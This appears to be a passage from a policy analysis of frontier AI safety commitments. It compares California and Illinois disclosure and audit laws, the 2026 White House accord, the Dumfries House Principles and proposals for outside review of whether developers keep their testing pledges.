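California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and audit their safeguards, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these reports cover the role of "any" third-party evaluators. Like "if at all" in the Seoul text, "any" allows a developer that used no outside evaluators to comply by saying so, so California has more or less turned the narrow reading of the Seoul pledge into law. The law improves on the pledge because a developer can now be penalized for silence, which had no consequences for Mistral in 2025.

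Illinois goes further with a law that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to independent verification. Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the law regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results.

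This compulsory review, however, checks compliance and does not test models. The framework has to address third-party evaluations, but a developer could say it uses them only in rare cases. An auditor could then find the developer fully compliant even if no outsider had ever tested its models for dangerous abilities.

Foreign developers probably fall under these laws if they are large enough and offer their models in those states. California's definitions depend on computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and on revenue, but not on where the company is based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

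Few of the nine are likely to meet both conditions for the main duties now. Samsung and Naver easily have the revenue but may not have a large enough model. Zhipu competes much closer to the frontier, but its revenue was far below $500 million when it went public. The thresholds may change, since California's technology department reviews the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. A state might also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

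*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It argues that the state still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. That seems right, and it applies equally to Illinois, where the quality of the audits will depend on who is available to carry them out.

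### The newest voluntary pledges

Governments and companies have kept making voluntary promises alongside these laws. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six American companies agreed to four layers of oversight for their frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others.

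The accord is firmer than the Seoul pledge about whether outsiders take part, because it has no equivalent of "if at all". But the outsiders' task is to assess whether the company's controls work, and both an evaluator who tests a model and an accountant who only inspects the paperwork could satisfy that wording.

The deadlines are also easier to meet than they sound. The companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, but as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and have no findings for a year. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according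 to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

None of the nine non-US signatories is part of the accord. It was an American arrangement from the start, so little can be inferred about them from their absence. Five American signatories of the Seoul commitments are also missing: Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Magic and Microsoft.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 had a more international setting. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then led the talks that produced ten principles. One is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

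The full list of signatories is unclear. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to participants rather than signatories, and adds Amazon and unnamed "other major technology companies". Every developer named in either account is American or American-owned. One of the nine could be among the unnamed companies, but there is no evidence of it. Even a foreign signature would prove little about testing, because the foundation says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

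### How to make such pledges checkable

One proposal is for outsiders to review whether companies follow their own frameworks, as G42 has promised to arrange. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of this review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
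| What the reviewer sees | Public documents, organisation charts and similar material | Also internal procedures, with staff interviews | Also records of daily practice, and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
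| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But reviewers may also leak secrets. One study counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by tracking which files reviewers open and keeping sensitive papers in a closed room.

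Cost is a more serious obstacle for several of the nine. Part of it is fixed however narrow the review is, so it burdens a young company much more than Google. A cheap review could also give the public false confidence if the reviewer found no problems but saw only organisation charts.

For the testing pledge in particular, a bigger limitation of compliance reviews is that they need a framework to check, and five of the nine companies had published none by December 2025. A reviewer also cannot enforce outside testing if the framework does not promise it, and Naver's does not. A simpler measure that might do more good is for companies to publish a short statement with each major release, naming the outside testers, the risks they examined and the dates. A reviewer could confirm the statement in a few days.

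The best argument for giving the AI summits a permanent secretariat is that somebody would have to collect these statements. Each summit has had a new host with its own priorities, and the hosts in Paris and Delhi did not take responsibility for checking promises made in Seoul. A small office could maintain the list of signatories, ask each of them the same questions every year, and publish the answers along with the names of those that did not reply. It would need no legal powers. Responses would probably vary, as they did in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where Zhipu answered a direct question candidly and Mistral ignored it. Companies would find it harder to ignore questions from an office set up by governments, though those governments might dislike having their own companies named for not replying.

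Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a far more powerful body, an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. It would grow out of the summits and the network of AI safety institutes. The first step would be to evaluate frontier models; agreeing on safeguards and monitoring whether countries comply would come later. Countries could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their rules. That threat would matter to the Emirates, which rely on imported chips, but less to China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades.

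### Did the pledge prepare the ground for law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can plausibly argue that the pledges helped shape later rules. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) states that the president's 2023 executive order on AI built on the companies' voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a document that closely resembles those the EU Code and the laws of California and Illinois now call for. A dozen companies had already written one by the time legislators acted, which made it hard to argue that the demand was impractical.

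The Seoul pledge probably deserves only part of the credit. Three leading developers had frameworks before the summit, and Singer and colleagues trace California's approach to the state's own report on frontier AI. The American sequence also didn't last, because the Trump administration rescinded the executive order.

Critics can argue that pledges also reduce the pressure for regulation. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" when he presented the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zhipu's use of its signature in advertising is a smaller example of the same problem.

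The defenders have the better case on frameworks, which went from a voluntary promise to binding law in about two years, but the critics are closer to the truth on outside testing. California requires only disclosure, South Korea does not require an outside tester, and Illinois will audit compliance. The EU's requirement is in a code that developers can decline to sign, so only Mistral and Cohere, of the nine developers, have a clear route from a voluntary signature to a test that a regulator can ask about.
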